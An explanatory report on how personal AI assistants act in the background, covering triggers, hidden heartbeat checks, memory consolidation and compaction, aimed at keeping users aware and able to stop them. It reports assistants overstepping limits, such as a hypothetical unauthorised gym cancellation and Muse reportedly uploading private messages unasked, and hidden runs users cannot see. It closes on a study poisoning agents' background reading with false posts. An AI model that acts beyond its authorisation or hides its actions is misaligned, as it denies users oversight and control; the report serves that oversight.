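# Keeping users aware of what personal AI assistants do in the background

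## What background actions are and which assistants take them

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that works with one person's accounts. It can read their email and calendar, browse the web, draft and send messages, and in some products spend their money. Chatbots such as ChatGPT originally worked only when somebody typed to them. Since 2025 their makers have also let them start work unprompted at a set hour, when an email arrives, or after an interval such as half an hour. As of December 2026 the best-known assistants of this kind are OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark, Anthropic's Claude Duet, and OpenClaw, an open-source program that can operate its user's computer.

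These products are meant to work without being prompted. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on persistent personal agents, proposes that such an agent should keep up its user's commitments while the user is unavailable, and act on inferred intent instead of waiting for a request. It also proposes that users keep the authority to revise goals and revoke delegation at every stage. These aims conflict more than the paper acknowledges, because users can only revoke a delegation they know about, and an agent that infers what to do may take on work its user has never heard of.

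### One example and five terms

For example, a user connects an email account and a calendar to an assistant and asks for a briefing at 7 each morning. Months earlier, in a chat about household spending, the user had mentioned wanting to cancel a gym membership, but nothing came of it. One morning, the briefing includes a paragraph about the gym.

The user is invented, but each part of the story has a counterpart in a real product. Claude Duet sends its user a brief every morning, drawing on connected email and calendar accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* quotes Anthropic's statement that Duet also "carries over your memory" from the user's existing Claude account, so a remark from an old chat could turn up in a new app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse will act on details a person "only mentioned once". In December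 2026, OpenAI suggested that a dot might flag a subscription "that's quietly gone up in price".

Five terms cover what happens in the example.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground run | A stretch of work the assistant does in direct answer to a message the user has just sent | The user types "Am I free on Friday?" and gets a reply |
| Background run | A stretch of work that a clock, an event or the system itself starts, with no new message from the user | At 7:00 the assistant goes through the night's email and writes the briefing |
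| Trigger | Whatever starts a background run | The clock reaching 7:00 |
| Persistent memory | Information that the system keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later runs | A saved note: "wants to cancel gym membership" |
| Background action | Anything a background run reads, writes, sends, buys or changes, including the assistant's own memory | Opening the gym's latest invoice, then saving a note that the fee has gone up |

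The last row is deliberately broad. People worry about sending and buying, and these are the actions makers mention when they describe approval prompts. Meta's examples of a sensitive action are sending an email and making a purchase. Opening an invoice and saving a note about it are smaller actions, but they determine what the assistant will bring up later, and the user is much less likely to hear about them.

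Makers of assistants use the word "background" loosely. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) promises an agent that works "quietly in the background" with the laptop closed or the phone locked, and Meta's launch post describes Muse carrying on after people close the app. Some of that is work the user has only just asked for. Whether a run is foreground or background depends on how it started, not on whether anyone was watching. If someone requests a comparison of energy tariffs and then shuts the laptop, the comparison is still a foreground run, however long it takes, because the user knows it is going on. If the assistant returns to the tariffs three weeks later because a price has changed, that is a background run, and the user may not know about it.

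A scheduled run also differs from an alarm clock in that it doesn't do the same thing every time. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who tried ChatGPT's scheduled tasks in their first days, explains in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (2025) that ChatGPT executes the user's prompt at the assigned time. The model applies the stored prompt to whatever is in the inbox by then, and in the memory if the product uses it. The user in the example wrote one sentence about a briefing and will get a different piece of work from it each day.

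### Four questions the user should be able to answer

Awareness here means correct knowledge of four things, and the simplest way to check for it is to ask the user:

1. Can it act while I am away?
2. What has it done?
3. What caused it?
4. How do I stop it?

People can do well on one of these and badly on the next. The user with the gym paragraph knows that the assistant works at 7, because they asked it to, and knows at least one thing it did, because they read the briefing. When asked why the gym came up, they guess that the gym sent a promotional email, but the assistant had actually matched an invoice with the remark from months before. So the user unsubscribes from the gym's mailing list, and the paragraph is back the next morning because the saved note, which they needed to delete, is still there. Another user may know exactly where the settings are but not know that there is anything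 to turn off.

Whether an assistant acts while the user is away can also change without the user doing anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that when dots launched on 29 September, access for Enterprise customers was in beta and off by default. By 2 December, OpenAI described dots as enabled by default on Enterprise plans. An employee who correctly believed in October that no such agent was running in their company's ChatGPT could therefore be wrong by the end of December.

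It is hard for users to know what an assistant has done when it finishes without sending a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a page of the project's documentation, describes a job named "Proactive check" that a new installation sets up once and that runs every 30 minutes by default. OpenClaw used to call this a heartbeat, meaning a timer that regularly wakes the assistant to decide whether anything needs doing. A check with nothing to report can end silently, so on a quiet day the user might see no message from up to 48 runs. The current version keeps a run history for each job, where users can look up what happened. According to earlier OpenClaw documentation, heartbeat runs created no background task records.

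Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, they "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". It also says that schedules in Spark are different from the scheduled actions in ordinary Gemini chats, so clearing one list may not clear the other.

### Three kinds of surprise

Users usually report a problem by saying "It did something I didn't expect," which can describe three situations that need different fixes.

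Suppose an assistant, running at 7 o'clock to prepare a briefing, emails the user's gym and cancels the membership. The user had mentioned wanting to cancel months ago, but had asked only for the briefing and never authorised the cancellation. Infobae relays a similar complaint about Muse from a journalist at the magazine *Inc.*, who said it had read and uploaded his private messages unasked. Preventing such actions requires a limit that either blocks them or makes the assistant ask first. Better reporting would only tell the user promptly about a cancellation they hadn't authorised.

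Suppose instead that in March the user told the assistant to cancel any subscription they hadn't used for six months. By September, when the assistant cancels their gym membership, the user has forgotten the instruction. The assistant has done what it was told, under what is best called a standing permission, which is consent given once that covers later actions of the same kind. An approval prompt in March would have changed nothing, because the user would have pressed yes. It helps to keep the permission visible, with a list of permissions still in force, an expiry date, and a reminder before the assistant uses it for the first time in months.

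In the milder version, the one the example began with, nothing is cancelled and the gym only appears in the briefing. The user authorised the briefing and wanted it to draw on their email, but hadn't pictured it bringing up an old remark, or doing so on a morning when they were reading it aloud to someone else. The problem was the timing or form, and blocking the briefing would take away something the user wants, so the fix is to adjust when messages come, how often, through which channel and on what subjects. Makers are visibly working on such controls. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) says users can have Muse turn its proactive suggestions off, down or up. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reports that Anthropic acknowledges Duet can misjudge urgency and plans to let users set how often it messages them and about what.

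But controls over messages do little about the other two situations and can make them worse. If a user turns the messages down because the assistant is a nuisance, it is still allowed to do everything it could before, and the user may hear less about it.

When a user complains about a background action, the designer can show them the record of it and ask which of their instructions allowed it. If neither of them can find one, the action was unauthorised. If the user finds an instruction they had lost track of, the problem was forgetting. If they remember the instruction but say they never thought it meant this, the problem was the action's timing or form. The designer can only tell these complaints apart if the product recorded what caused the action, and otherwise has to guess at the fix.

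Broad goals make it harder to tell which actions a user has authorised. Meta invites people to share a goal with Muse, which then makes a plan and "advances the work on its own". A user who has said "help me spend less" and has also complained about the gym has arguably authorised something, but it would be a stretch to say they had authorised cancelling their membership. When an assistant relies only on a general goal and an inference from memory, it seems safer to count an action as unauthorised until the assistant has asked the user, at least if the action is hard to undo.

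### From reminders to always-on agents

Assistants went from reminders to agents that run all day in less than two years. On 14 January 2025, OpenAI announced a beta of scheduled tasks in ChatGPT for Plus, Team and Pro subscribers. The announcement, which Stuff (2025) reproduces, offered "one-time reminders or recurring actions". *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) gives a weekly personalised news briefing as a typical use. Users wrote the instruction and picked the time, so there was fairly little to surprise them.

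OpenAI released Pulse in preview to Pro users on mobile on 25 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) opens with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Users no longer had to write an instruction. Pulse chose what to research based on their past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar, though it still only produced something for them to read.

OpenClaw went further because it could act. By 24 March 2026, Sawers (2026) had called it viral in *How Anthropic is turning Claude into an ‘always-on’ agent*, on the blog of the software company Tessl, and had presented Anthropic's new background features for Claude as part of the same trend. Gizmodo's report on Google's 19 May 2026 announcement of Gemini Spark also credits OpenClaw with starting the craze for personal agents. Spark runs in Google's cloud, so it keeps working when the user's devices are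 off. Times or events can trigger it. Google's examples are a news update at 8 every morning and a proposed change of itinerary when a flight is delayed.

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. It was also free for most uses, which attracted many more users. The Week's *Muse* reports 11 million downloads in the US and Canada by its UK launch in November. Downloads overstate regular use, and Infobae cites an estimate by the analytics firm Apptopia of 600,000 daily users in the US a few weeks after launch.

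OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, described in its release notes as "always-on agents" that make progress between conversations. The same day, it began letting changes in connected apps start ChatGPT automations. Dots were at first available only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and to Enterprise customers as an optional beta. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, with a waitlist for paying subscribers in the US. Duet checks the user's connected accounts every few hours. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes the company's explanation that checking nonstop would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster.

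On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The next day, *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, covered the European launch and described Muse and Duet as not yet available in Europe, although Muse had reached the UK the month before. The people who now have such an assistant differ from those who typed out a schedule for ChatGPT in January 2025. Many installed a free app, and some work for a company where the agent was already switched on.

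## Finding everything that can start the assistant

The first step in finding out what an assistant does unprompted is to list everything that can trigger it. Users create some triggers in a chat and then forget them. Makers add others when someone installs the product or connects an account. The product's task screen may not show them all.

### Five classes of trigger

It helps to search for one class at a time. There are five:

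1. Set time. The clock reaches 7:00 and the briefing starts.
2. Outside event. Another program reports that something has happened, such as a new email, and the assistant starts in response.
3. Watched condition. The assistant looks at something again and again, such as a price or a web page, and tells the user when it changes.
4. Heartbeat. Half an hour has passed, so the assistant wakes and checks whether anything needs doing.
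5. Idle time. The assistant has no assigned work, so it looks for some.

People ask for events and watched conditions in the same words, but the two produce very different amounts of background work. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example request "Let me know when my package is delivered." In response, ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail under the name "Package Delivery Watch". It may search the inbox 24 times a day to send the one message the user asked for. An event trigger would start the assistant only when an email arrived.

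The model decides what to do at each heartbeat only when it runs, though a heartbeat can resemble a task scheduled for a set time because both follow a clock. A user who asks for a 7:00 briefing knows what the 7:00 run is for, but can't tell from a heartbeat's schedule what the assistant will do at 10:30.

For each trigger, a reviewer should record who created it, where the product stores it, when it ends, and whether a run that finds nothing leaves a trace the user can see. A product may store triggers on a task page, on a settings screen, in a text file or in a single conversation, and a user who clears one of these may leave triggers in the others running. Without a visible trace, users can't tell whether the assistant checked and found nothing or stopped working.

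The search itself needs a test account and a few days:

1. Open a new account and write down every task, automation and switch that is there before asking the assistant for anything.
2. Connect email, calendar, bank and other accounts one at a time, and go through the lists again after each.
3. Ask for one task of each class in ordinary words, and note what the assistant sets up and where it appears.
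4. Read the help pages of neighbouring features. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has automations separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks.
5. Leave the account alone for several days, then compare the list with whatever records exist, such as run histories, the connected accounts' access logs and the remaining usage allowance.

The waiting period can expose triggers that the screens leave out. According to OpenAI, a scheduled task in an ordinary chat can use up allowance even when it posts nothing. An allowance that shrinks while nobody is typing is therefore a sign of background runs, though it doesn't show what the assistant did or what started it.

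### OpenClaw's heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw's documentation explains each heartbeat setting, which makes it useful for seeing how an assistant can run all day without its user noticing. The steps below follow OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* as of May 2026, before the project rebuilt the feature.

The first trigger is the heartbeat timer, which fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if OpenClaw detects that the user has connected Anthropic's models through an account login or token. OpenClaw postpones a heartbeat if the agent is busy. Users can restrict heartbeats to certain hours, but by default they run day and night.

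OpenClaw then looks for HEARTBEAT.md, a text file in the agent's workspace that holds a checklist. Each item can have its own interval, such as every 30 minutes for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar, and OpenClaw gives the model only the items that are due. If the file contains only blank lines and headings, OpenClaw skips the run. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do, so deleting the checklist does not stop the checks.

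Next, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt as a user message. The prompt asks the model to read the checklist and follow it strictly, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. The instruction about old tasks works only to the extent that the model follows it. The same page describes the default prompt as a nudge to review outstanding tasks and check in on the user, but the prompt printed there contains neither instruction. Reviewers should read the prompt a product actually sends and treat descriptions of it with some caution.

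The model now takes a full turn, in which it can use its tools to read email, search the web or change files. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026 and point out that the model processes a heartbeat much like any other message from the user. By default, the heartbeat also runs in the same session as the user's own conversation, so what the model reads during this half-hourly check can stay there for later. According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat sent with the full history uses about 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

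OpenClaw checks whether the model's reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK. If it does, OpenClaw removes the marker and discards any remaining text of 300 characters or fewer. For example, if the model wrote "Moved two newsletters to the archive. HEARTBEAT_OK", the user would not see the first sentence, even though it reports a change to their mailbox.

Two display settings control what else OpenClaw delivers to the user. The showOk setting covers a bare HEARTBEAT_OK and is off by default, while showAlerts covers replies that call for attention and is on by default. With these defaults, a run without an alert sends no message. It also leaves nothing in the visible chat, because OpenClaw's chat screens hide the heartbeat prompt and the bare acknowledgement, and Zhang and colleagues found that the screens don't show the tool calls in between.

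The underlying session transcript can still contain HEARTBEAT_OK turns, though few users are likely to read it. In February 2026 somebody proposed removing these turns. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this would not keep other material from background runs out of the shared session. It would also remove one of the few places where a user could find out that a quiet check had happened.

Even an alert may not reach the user's phone, because a separate setting, `target`, determines which outside channel receives it, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. In the 16 January version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), `target` defaulted to the last contact used. By May it defaulted to "none", which lets the run happen but sends no message to an outside channel. Someone who talked to OpenClaw only through WhatsApp could therefore have `showAlerts` switched on and still receive no alerts.

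According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat check can still run when the user has turned off only its alerts. The program skips the check if the user has turned off showOk, showAlerts and the setting for status indicators, or has set the interval to zero.

The default interval has stayed at 30 minutes through all these versions, except for particular model providers. Most other parts of the heartbeat have changed now that OpenClaw runs it as an ordinary job called the Proactive check. The program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running, and an upgrade tool moves the old checklist into the job's private notes. The special display settings are gone. A check with nothing to report now returns NO_REPLY instead of HEARTBEAT_OK, and still shows nothing in the chat.

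The new design makes the reviewer's search much easier. One command, `openclaw automations list --all`, lists the jobs, including disabled ones, and a deleted Proactive check stays deleted after a restart. But the list doesn't cover everything that can start the assistant. Even after a user removes every automation, OpenClaw can start a follow-up in the original conversation when a background command finishes, a task becomes blocked or a restart completes.

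### ChatGPT's scheduled tasks

In ChatGPT, users usually create a trigger by asking for it. In Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, the reviewer typed a request for a stock price every afternoon at 4. ChatGPT added a small tile to the conversation with the task's name, its frequency and a switch to pause it. When the reviewer asked for 5 o'clock instead, the tile updated.

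A tile is easy to lose in an old conversation. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a Scheduled page where users can also pause, edit and delete tasks (Engadget, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, 2026). OpenAI was retiring Pulse and folding it into scheduled tasks (The Decoder, *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*). The feature required a paid plan at first (Sood, *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*, 2026), but OpenAI opened it to free users in August.

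OpenAI limits both the number of tasks and how often they run:

| Plan | Active tasks | Most frequent recurring schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 | Once a day |
| Go | 3 | Once an hour |
| Plus | 5 | Once an hour |
| Business, Edu | 10 | Once an hour |
| Pro, Enterprise | 15 | Once an hour |

Even with these limits, five hourly tasks on a Plus plan add up to 120 background runs a day, and 15 on a Pro plan add up to 360.

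The hourly maximum doesn't apply to tasks that start on an outside event. Since 25 August 2026, OpenAI has let Plus and Pro users start such tasks from new Gmail messages, messages in a Slack channel and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These tasks run in ChatGPT Work, which The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. All of a user's event-triggered tasks combined can currently run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, and ChatGPT may group several events together.

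Connecting Gmail doesn't by itself create an event trigger. To create one, the user describes a task, then reviews its trigger, condition and prompt. The condition deserves the most attention because it determines who can start the assistant. The user can limit a Gmail task to emails from a particular sender or with a particular subject. Without such a filter, anyone who knows the user's address can start a run by emailing them.

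Event triggers can also exist outside these tasks. If a connected app supports it, an existing ChatGPT conversation can receive updates from the app, such as new messages in a Slack channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. A reviewer should test whether these subscriptions appear on the Scheduled page and what happens to them when the user closes or archives the conversation.

A one-time ChatGPT task ends after it runs, a recurring task can have an end date, and a monitoring task can stop when it meets a condition set in advance. OpenAI can also pause a task automatically when it is inactive, when it needs the user's approval, or when the user archives or deletes its chat. Automatic pausing limits work that nobody reads any more, but someone waiting for news of a security update may think there is no update when the task has paused.

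Android Authority's test shows that users can learn little from silence, even when the task is running. The reviewer asked ChatGPT to watch a software project on GitHub for critical security updates. Several days passed without a notification, and the reviewer assumed there was no new code. On the fifth day an important security patch came out and ChatGPT sent an alert. When the reviewer asked why it had taken so long, ChatGPT replied that the project had received only minor patches that didn't warrant a notification. This is one person's experience, and a chatbot's explanation of its own past behaviour isn't a log. Still, the reviewer couldn't tell from the silence whether nothing had changed or ChatGPT had left something out.

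ChatGPT can also have a scheduled task that the user never asked for. OpenAI says that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT Finances, its tool for tracking spending and investments, may create a task called "Weekly finances update". People who already used Finances may get a one-time notification when OpenAI adds the task. OpenAI's help page includes the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?", which suggests that it expects the task to surprise some users. Users can pause or delete the task on the Scheduled page if they think to look there.

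### Proactive research in dots

A dot also works when nobody has given it a task, in a mode that OpenAI calls proactive research. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, described this mode at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference. According to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report, the dot reviews what it knows about the user, earlier conversations and the resources it can access at regular intervals. It then looks into how it could be more useful and proposes something.

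A dot's research belongs under idle time, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* describes it as what a dot does when it has no assigned task. The research happens at regular intervals, like a heartbeat, but the dot picks its own subject. A reviewer should also record the interval if OpenAI discloses it, because "always-on" could mean a check every ten minutes or twice a day.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, OpenAI says a dot does this research in the apps the user has connected, with read-only tools that can't send messages, change content in apps, or control the user's browser or computer. If these restrictions work as OpenAI describes, misjudged research can't by itself result in an email.

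The read-only limit applies only to the research mode. According to Chaco Prensa, TechCrunch found that users could not restrict a dot to read-only access when connecting cloud storage. Users who wanted to prevent changes to their files had to rely on OpenAI to keep the research separate from the dot's other work.

Research can also lead to action indirectly. Engadget relays OpenAI's example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved. If the dot noticed during proactive research, it must have sent the invoice outside that mode, because the research tools can't send messages. In that case, a search the dot chose to run led to an email to somebody else once the user approved, and a record that begins with the approval would omit that search.

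Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a dot may save private notes from its read-only research. The read-only limit prevents changes to the user's apps, but the dot can still add to its own stored information. A reviewer should find out whether users can open those notes and whether later runs use them.

Since December, users have been able to see some of this activity in a dot's profile. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the profile shows work in progress, recent results and what the dot is "keeping an eye on in the background". Users can delete tasks there. Research that ended without a proposal is the case to test, because it produces no message that would prompt anyone to open the profile.

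OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, so that a user can copy the dot on an email thread about arranging a meeting. Each reply could then be an outside event that starts the dot, and most replies would come from people other than its user.

### How Muse, Gemini Spark and Claude Duet compare

The makers of the other three assistants describe similar triggers. The table's entries for Muse and Spark come from Meta's and Google's announcements and help pages, and those for Duet come from press reports of what Anthropic said at its launch. All of these are the companies' descriptions of their own products. The last column lists what a reviewer would need to establish by testing.

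| Product | What can start it | How often | Closest counterpart | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | A goal the user has shared, which Muse advances on its own; its own search for things to suggest | Users can turn suggestions off, down or up | Proactive research in dots | Whether "off" stops the search or only the messages |
| Google's Gemini Spark | Set times, such as a news update at 8:00; events, such as a delayed flight | As scheduled, or when the event happens | ChatGPT's scheduled and event-triggered tasks | Whether Spark waits for a notice of the delay or keeps looking up the flight |
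| Anthropic's Claude Duet | A regular check of connected accounts; a morning brief | Every few hours; once a day | OpenClaw's heartbeat | Whether a check with nothing to report leaves an entry the user can find |

If "every few hours" means every three, Duet makes eight checks a day, compared with OpenClaw's 48. But each check can still cover all the email that has arrived since the previous one, so a longer interval doesn't necessarily mean the assistant reads less. The interval mainly affects how soon the user hears about something.

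Muse's setting needs the closest look because turning suggestions off might stop Muse from searching the user's accounts for things to suggest, or it might only hide the results while the search continues. Users who turn suggestions off for privacy would want the search to stop. OpenClaw's old alert setting could silence a heartbeat without stopping it, so it isn't safe to assume that Muse's setting stops the search.

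### The trigger list for the morning briefing

The user with the gym paragraph thinks of their assistant as something that runs at 7 each morning. Suppose it combines functions found in ChatGPT, dots and OpenClaw, and that the user has asked it for a few other things over the year. They connected a bank account during the chat about household spending, once asked about a parcel, and set up a summary of emails from their landlord. A full list of triggers would look like this:

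| Trigger | Class | Who created it | Where to find it | When it ends | After a run that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing at 7:00 | Set time | The user, in a chat | Task page | When the user deletes it | A short briefing still arrives |
| Email from the landlord | Outside event | The user, who reviewed the condition | Task page | When the user deletes it or disconnects the email account | No message if the email needs no summary |
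| Parcel watch | Watched condition | The user asked for news of a parcel; the assistant chose hourly checks | Task page | When a delivery email arrives | No message, but some allowance used |
| Weekly finances update | Set time | The product, when the user connected the bank account | Task page | When the user deletes it | The update still arrives |
| Proactive check, every 30 minutes | Heartbeat | The product, during setup | List of automations | When the user disables or deletes it | No message, but an entry in the run history |
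| Research between tasks | Idle time | The product, as part of the agent | Agent's profile, if it appears at all | Unclear until the reviewer finds a switch | No message; test whether the profile shows it |

The user knowingly created the briefing and the landlord task. They also asked for the parcel watch, but didn't picture an hourly search of their inbox, which could go on for months if the courier left the parcel at the door and never sent an email. The finances update, the half-hourly check and the research came with the product or with a connected account. The user agreed to the installation or the connection, but may never have heard of the triggers it added.

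The user can't tell from the briefing alone which run first opened the gym's invoice. The 7:00 run may have opened it while going through the night's email, the half-hourly check may have found it at 2:30, or the research may have matched it with the old remark about cancelling. Deleting the briefing would remove the paragraph in any case, but if the half-hourly check or the research opened the invoice, the assistant could go on reading the gym's emails without mentioning them.

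## Tracing what memory adds to a background run

With a complete list of triggers, a reviewer knows when the assistant can start work, but not why a 7:00 briefing would bring up a gym membership. The clock has nothing to do with gyms, and the user only asked for a briefing. The subject came from persistent memory. To find out how it got into the briefing, the reviewer has to follow one piece of information from the moment it entered the system to the action it affected, and establish four things:

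1. Who wrote it. The user may have asked the assistant to save it, the model may have saved it unasked during a chat, or a background process may have written it later.
2. Where the product stores it.
3. When the model gets to read it.
4. What it changes. It could affect the subject of a message, a choice between two options, an action, or another saved note.

A saved note affects a run only if the product includes it in the text the model reads. Some notes are included every time and others only when a search finds them, so a note's presence in memory doesn't prove that it influenced anything. A reviewer with a test account can check by deleting the note and repeating the run on the same inbox. This takes several repeats because the model's output varies even when nothing has changed.

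### ChatGPT's memory since June 2026

ChatGPT used to keep a list of saved memories that users had to update themselves. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that rewrites these memories in the background, so each rewrite is itself a background action. OpenAI calls this dreaming, though the general term is memory consolidation. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026), the new version went first to Plus and Pro users in the US and updates memories automatically from details they share in chats.

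OpenAI's *Dreaming* attributes the change to stale and incorrect memories, and to the difficulty of running memory for hundreds of millions of users over several years. Thurrott quotes one of OpenAI's examples of an old-style memory, "I'm training for a marathon", which is no longer true some months later but stays on the list unless someone removes it. The remark about cancelling the gym can go stale in the same way. Consolidation could retire the old note if the user later tells ChatGPT that they have started going again, but if they change their mind without mentioning it in a chat, ChatGPT may have nothing to correct the note with.

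Users can review the result on the Memory Summary page in the personalisation settings. A reviewer should test whether the page shows which conversation each item came from and when, and whether ChatGPT ever uses something from an old chat that the summary leaves out.

Some settings also affect what gets into memory. OpenAI says that temporary chats create no memories, but saving one turns it into a regular chat, which can inform later answers. If a user turns on Computer History, a Mac app feature that is off by default, ChatGPT can refer to their activity in other apps and on websites, so a later answer could draw on something they never typed into ChatGPT. Users can also limit memory to a single project, but ChatGPT Work isn't available in such projects, so they can't use this setting to isolate an event-triggered task.

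### OpenClaw's files and its nightly rewrite

OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files the user can open, which makes it easier to trace what memory adds to a background run. The table combines OpenClaw's *Memory overview* and *Memory architecture*.

| File | What it holds | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USER.md | Preferences and facts about the user | The nightly consolidation job, or the model when the user asks | At the start of a session |
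| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The nightly consolidation job, or the model when the user asks | At the start of a session |
| Daily notes | Observations and summaries from each day | The model as it works, often unasked | When a search finds them; recent ones also load after the user resets the chat |
| DREAMS.md | A diary of what consolidation did | The nightly consolidation job | Not loaded; it is there for people to read |

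OpenClaw phrases the entries in USER.md as directives that start with words such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer", which can turn a passing comment into a firm rule. A user who once said it was handy to see a bill over breakfast might find "Always include bills in the morning briefing". *Memory architecture* has each entry carry the date on which OpenClaw observed the preference, but *Memory overview* tells writers to leave dates out. Opening the file to check is worthwhile, because neither the user nor the model can tell how old an undated directive is.

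OpenClaw turns some remarks into triggers. If the user says "remind me Friday", it creates a scheduled job. If the user asks it to mention something whenever a certain subject comes up, it stores the request in a database. When a later message matches, it adds the request to the model's input without showing the user. By default it does this at most three times, at least 24 hours apart, and drops the request after 90 days. A reviewer who looks only at the list of jobs would miss the stored requests.

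The consolidation job runs at 3:00 each night by default. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* divides it into three phases. The "light" phase collects recent material and removes duplicates, and the "REM" phase looks for recurring themes. Only the "deep" phase changes MEMORY.md. It scores each candidate on six measures, giving the most weight to relevance (0.30) and how often the item has come up (0.24). A candidate must also have turned up in enough searches, including enough different ones. A model then decides which entries to add, merge or replace, and code rejects any rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries.

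OpenClaw saves the previous version of the file and briefly records the changes in DREAMS.md, but sends no chat message. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* described the job as opt-in. It is now on by default, so someone who never changed the setting may now have a nightly background run that edits their assistant's memory of them.

### How compaction can drop "ask me first"

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. The built-in method does this by the time the session fills three quarters of the available space. The complete transcript stays on disk, but from then on the model works from the summary and the most recent messages. OpenClaw doesn't notify the user of routine compaction unless they have switched on notices.

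Suppose in March the user asks the assistant to keep on top of their subscriptions, and a few messages later adds, "Ask me first before you cancel anything." They keep using the same session for weeks, and the half-hourly checks add to it. Compaction then produces a summary that reads, "User wants help managing subscriptions. Gym is the most expensive." Both sentences are correct, but the summary omits the condition, so the next run starts with permission to manage subscriptions and no instruction to ask before cancelling.

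OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains enough of the process to show several ways this could happen:

- The model that writes the summary may never see the condition. OpenClaw gives it at most 160,000 characters of conversation and reserves a quarter of that for the user's older messages. If they don't all fit, OpenClaw takes a sample spread across the history.
- The summary may leave the condition out. OpenClaw checks summaries for their structure, pending requests and exact identifiers such as order numbers. A rule about future cancellations isn't obviously any of these. If a summary keeps failing the check, OpenClaw uses the best one it has and warns the user that older details may be lost.
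- There may be no new summary at all. If the summarising model takes too long, OpenClaw can drop older messages, carry the previous summary forward and continue, with no notice in the chat.

OpenClaw does more to preserve the task itself. It keeps a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions so that the assistant doesn't lose it. But if the user sent "keep on top of my subscriptions" and "ask me first" as separate messages, the first could outlast the second.

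As a safeguard, OpenClaw silently runs an extra turn before compaction to remind the model to save anything important. The model usually gives an empty reply so that "the user never sees this turn", according to a copy of the early 2026 documentation that darkfire514 posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model saves to the daily note, which later runs may read only if a search finds it. The nightly job can promote the condition to MEMORY.md, but it favours items that keep turning up in searches. This scoring suits a rule such as "ask me first" badly, because the rule is needed most when nobody has thought to look for it.

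The user can ask the assistant to write the rule directly into MEMORY.md, which is better but not safe. When that file grows too long, OpenClaw leaves it intact on disk but shortens the copy it gives the model. A user could open the file, see the rule and wrongly conclude that the model received it too.

All of these methods keep an instruction in the model's context, but the model still has to follow it. OpenClaw acknowledges that memory "does not enforce policy" and points users to approval settings for firm limits. If code blocks every cancellation until the user presses a button, compaction makes no difference, because the block doesn't depend on what the model has read. A reviewer can test which kind of limit a product has by setting a condition, forcing a compaction (with `/compact` in OpenClaw), and then giving the assistant a reason to break the condition.

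### What background reading leaves behind

Memory can also contain information the user never put there. Zhang and colleagues tested how often false information passed from a background check into the assistant's later advice, and whether it survived in long-term memory. They used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, in which heartbeats shared a session with the user's conversation.

The researchers built a private replica of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, so that no real user or agent would see the false posts. Five OpenClaw agents used it, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and differing only in the personality written into their settings, which ranged from bold to sceptical. The nine test cases covered three domains. In software security, the agent advised on which version of a program to install. In finance, it chose between two fictional investment products.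 The academic cases tested whether it would treat non-existent papers as real. The posts contained false claims but no instructions to the agent. A second copy of the model judged whether each answer had acted on the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

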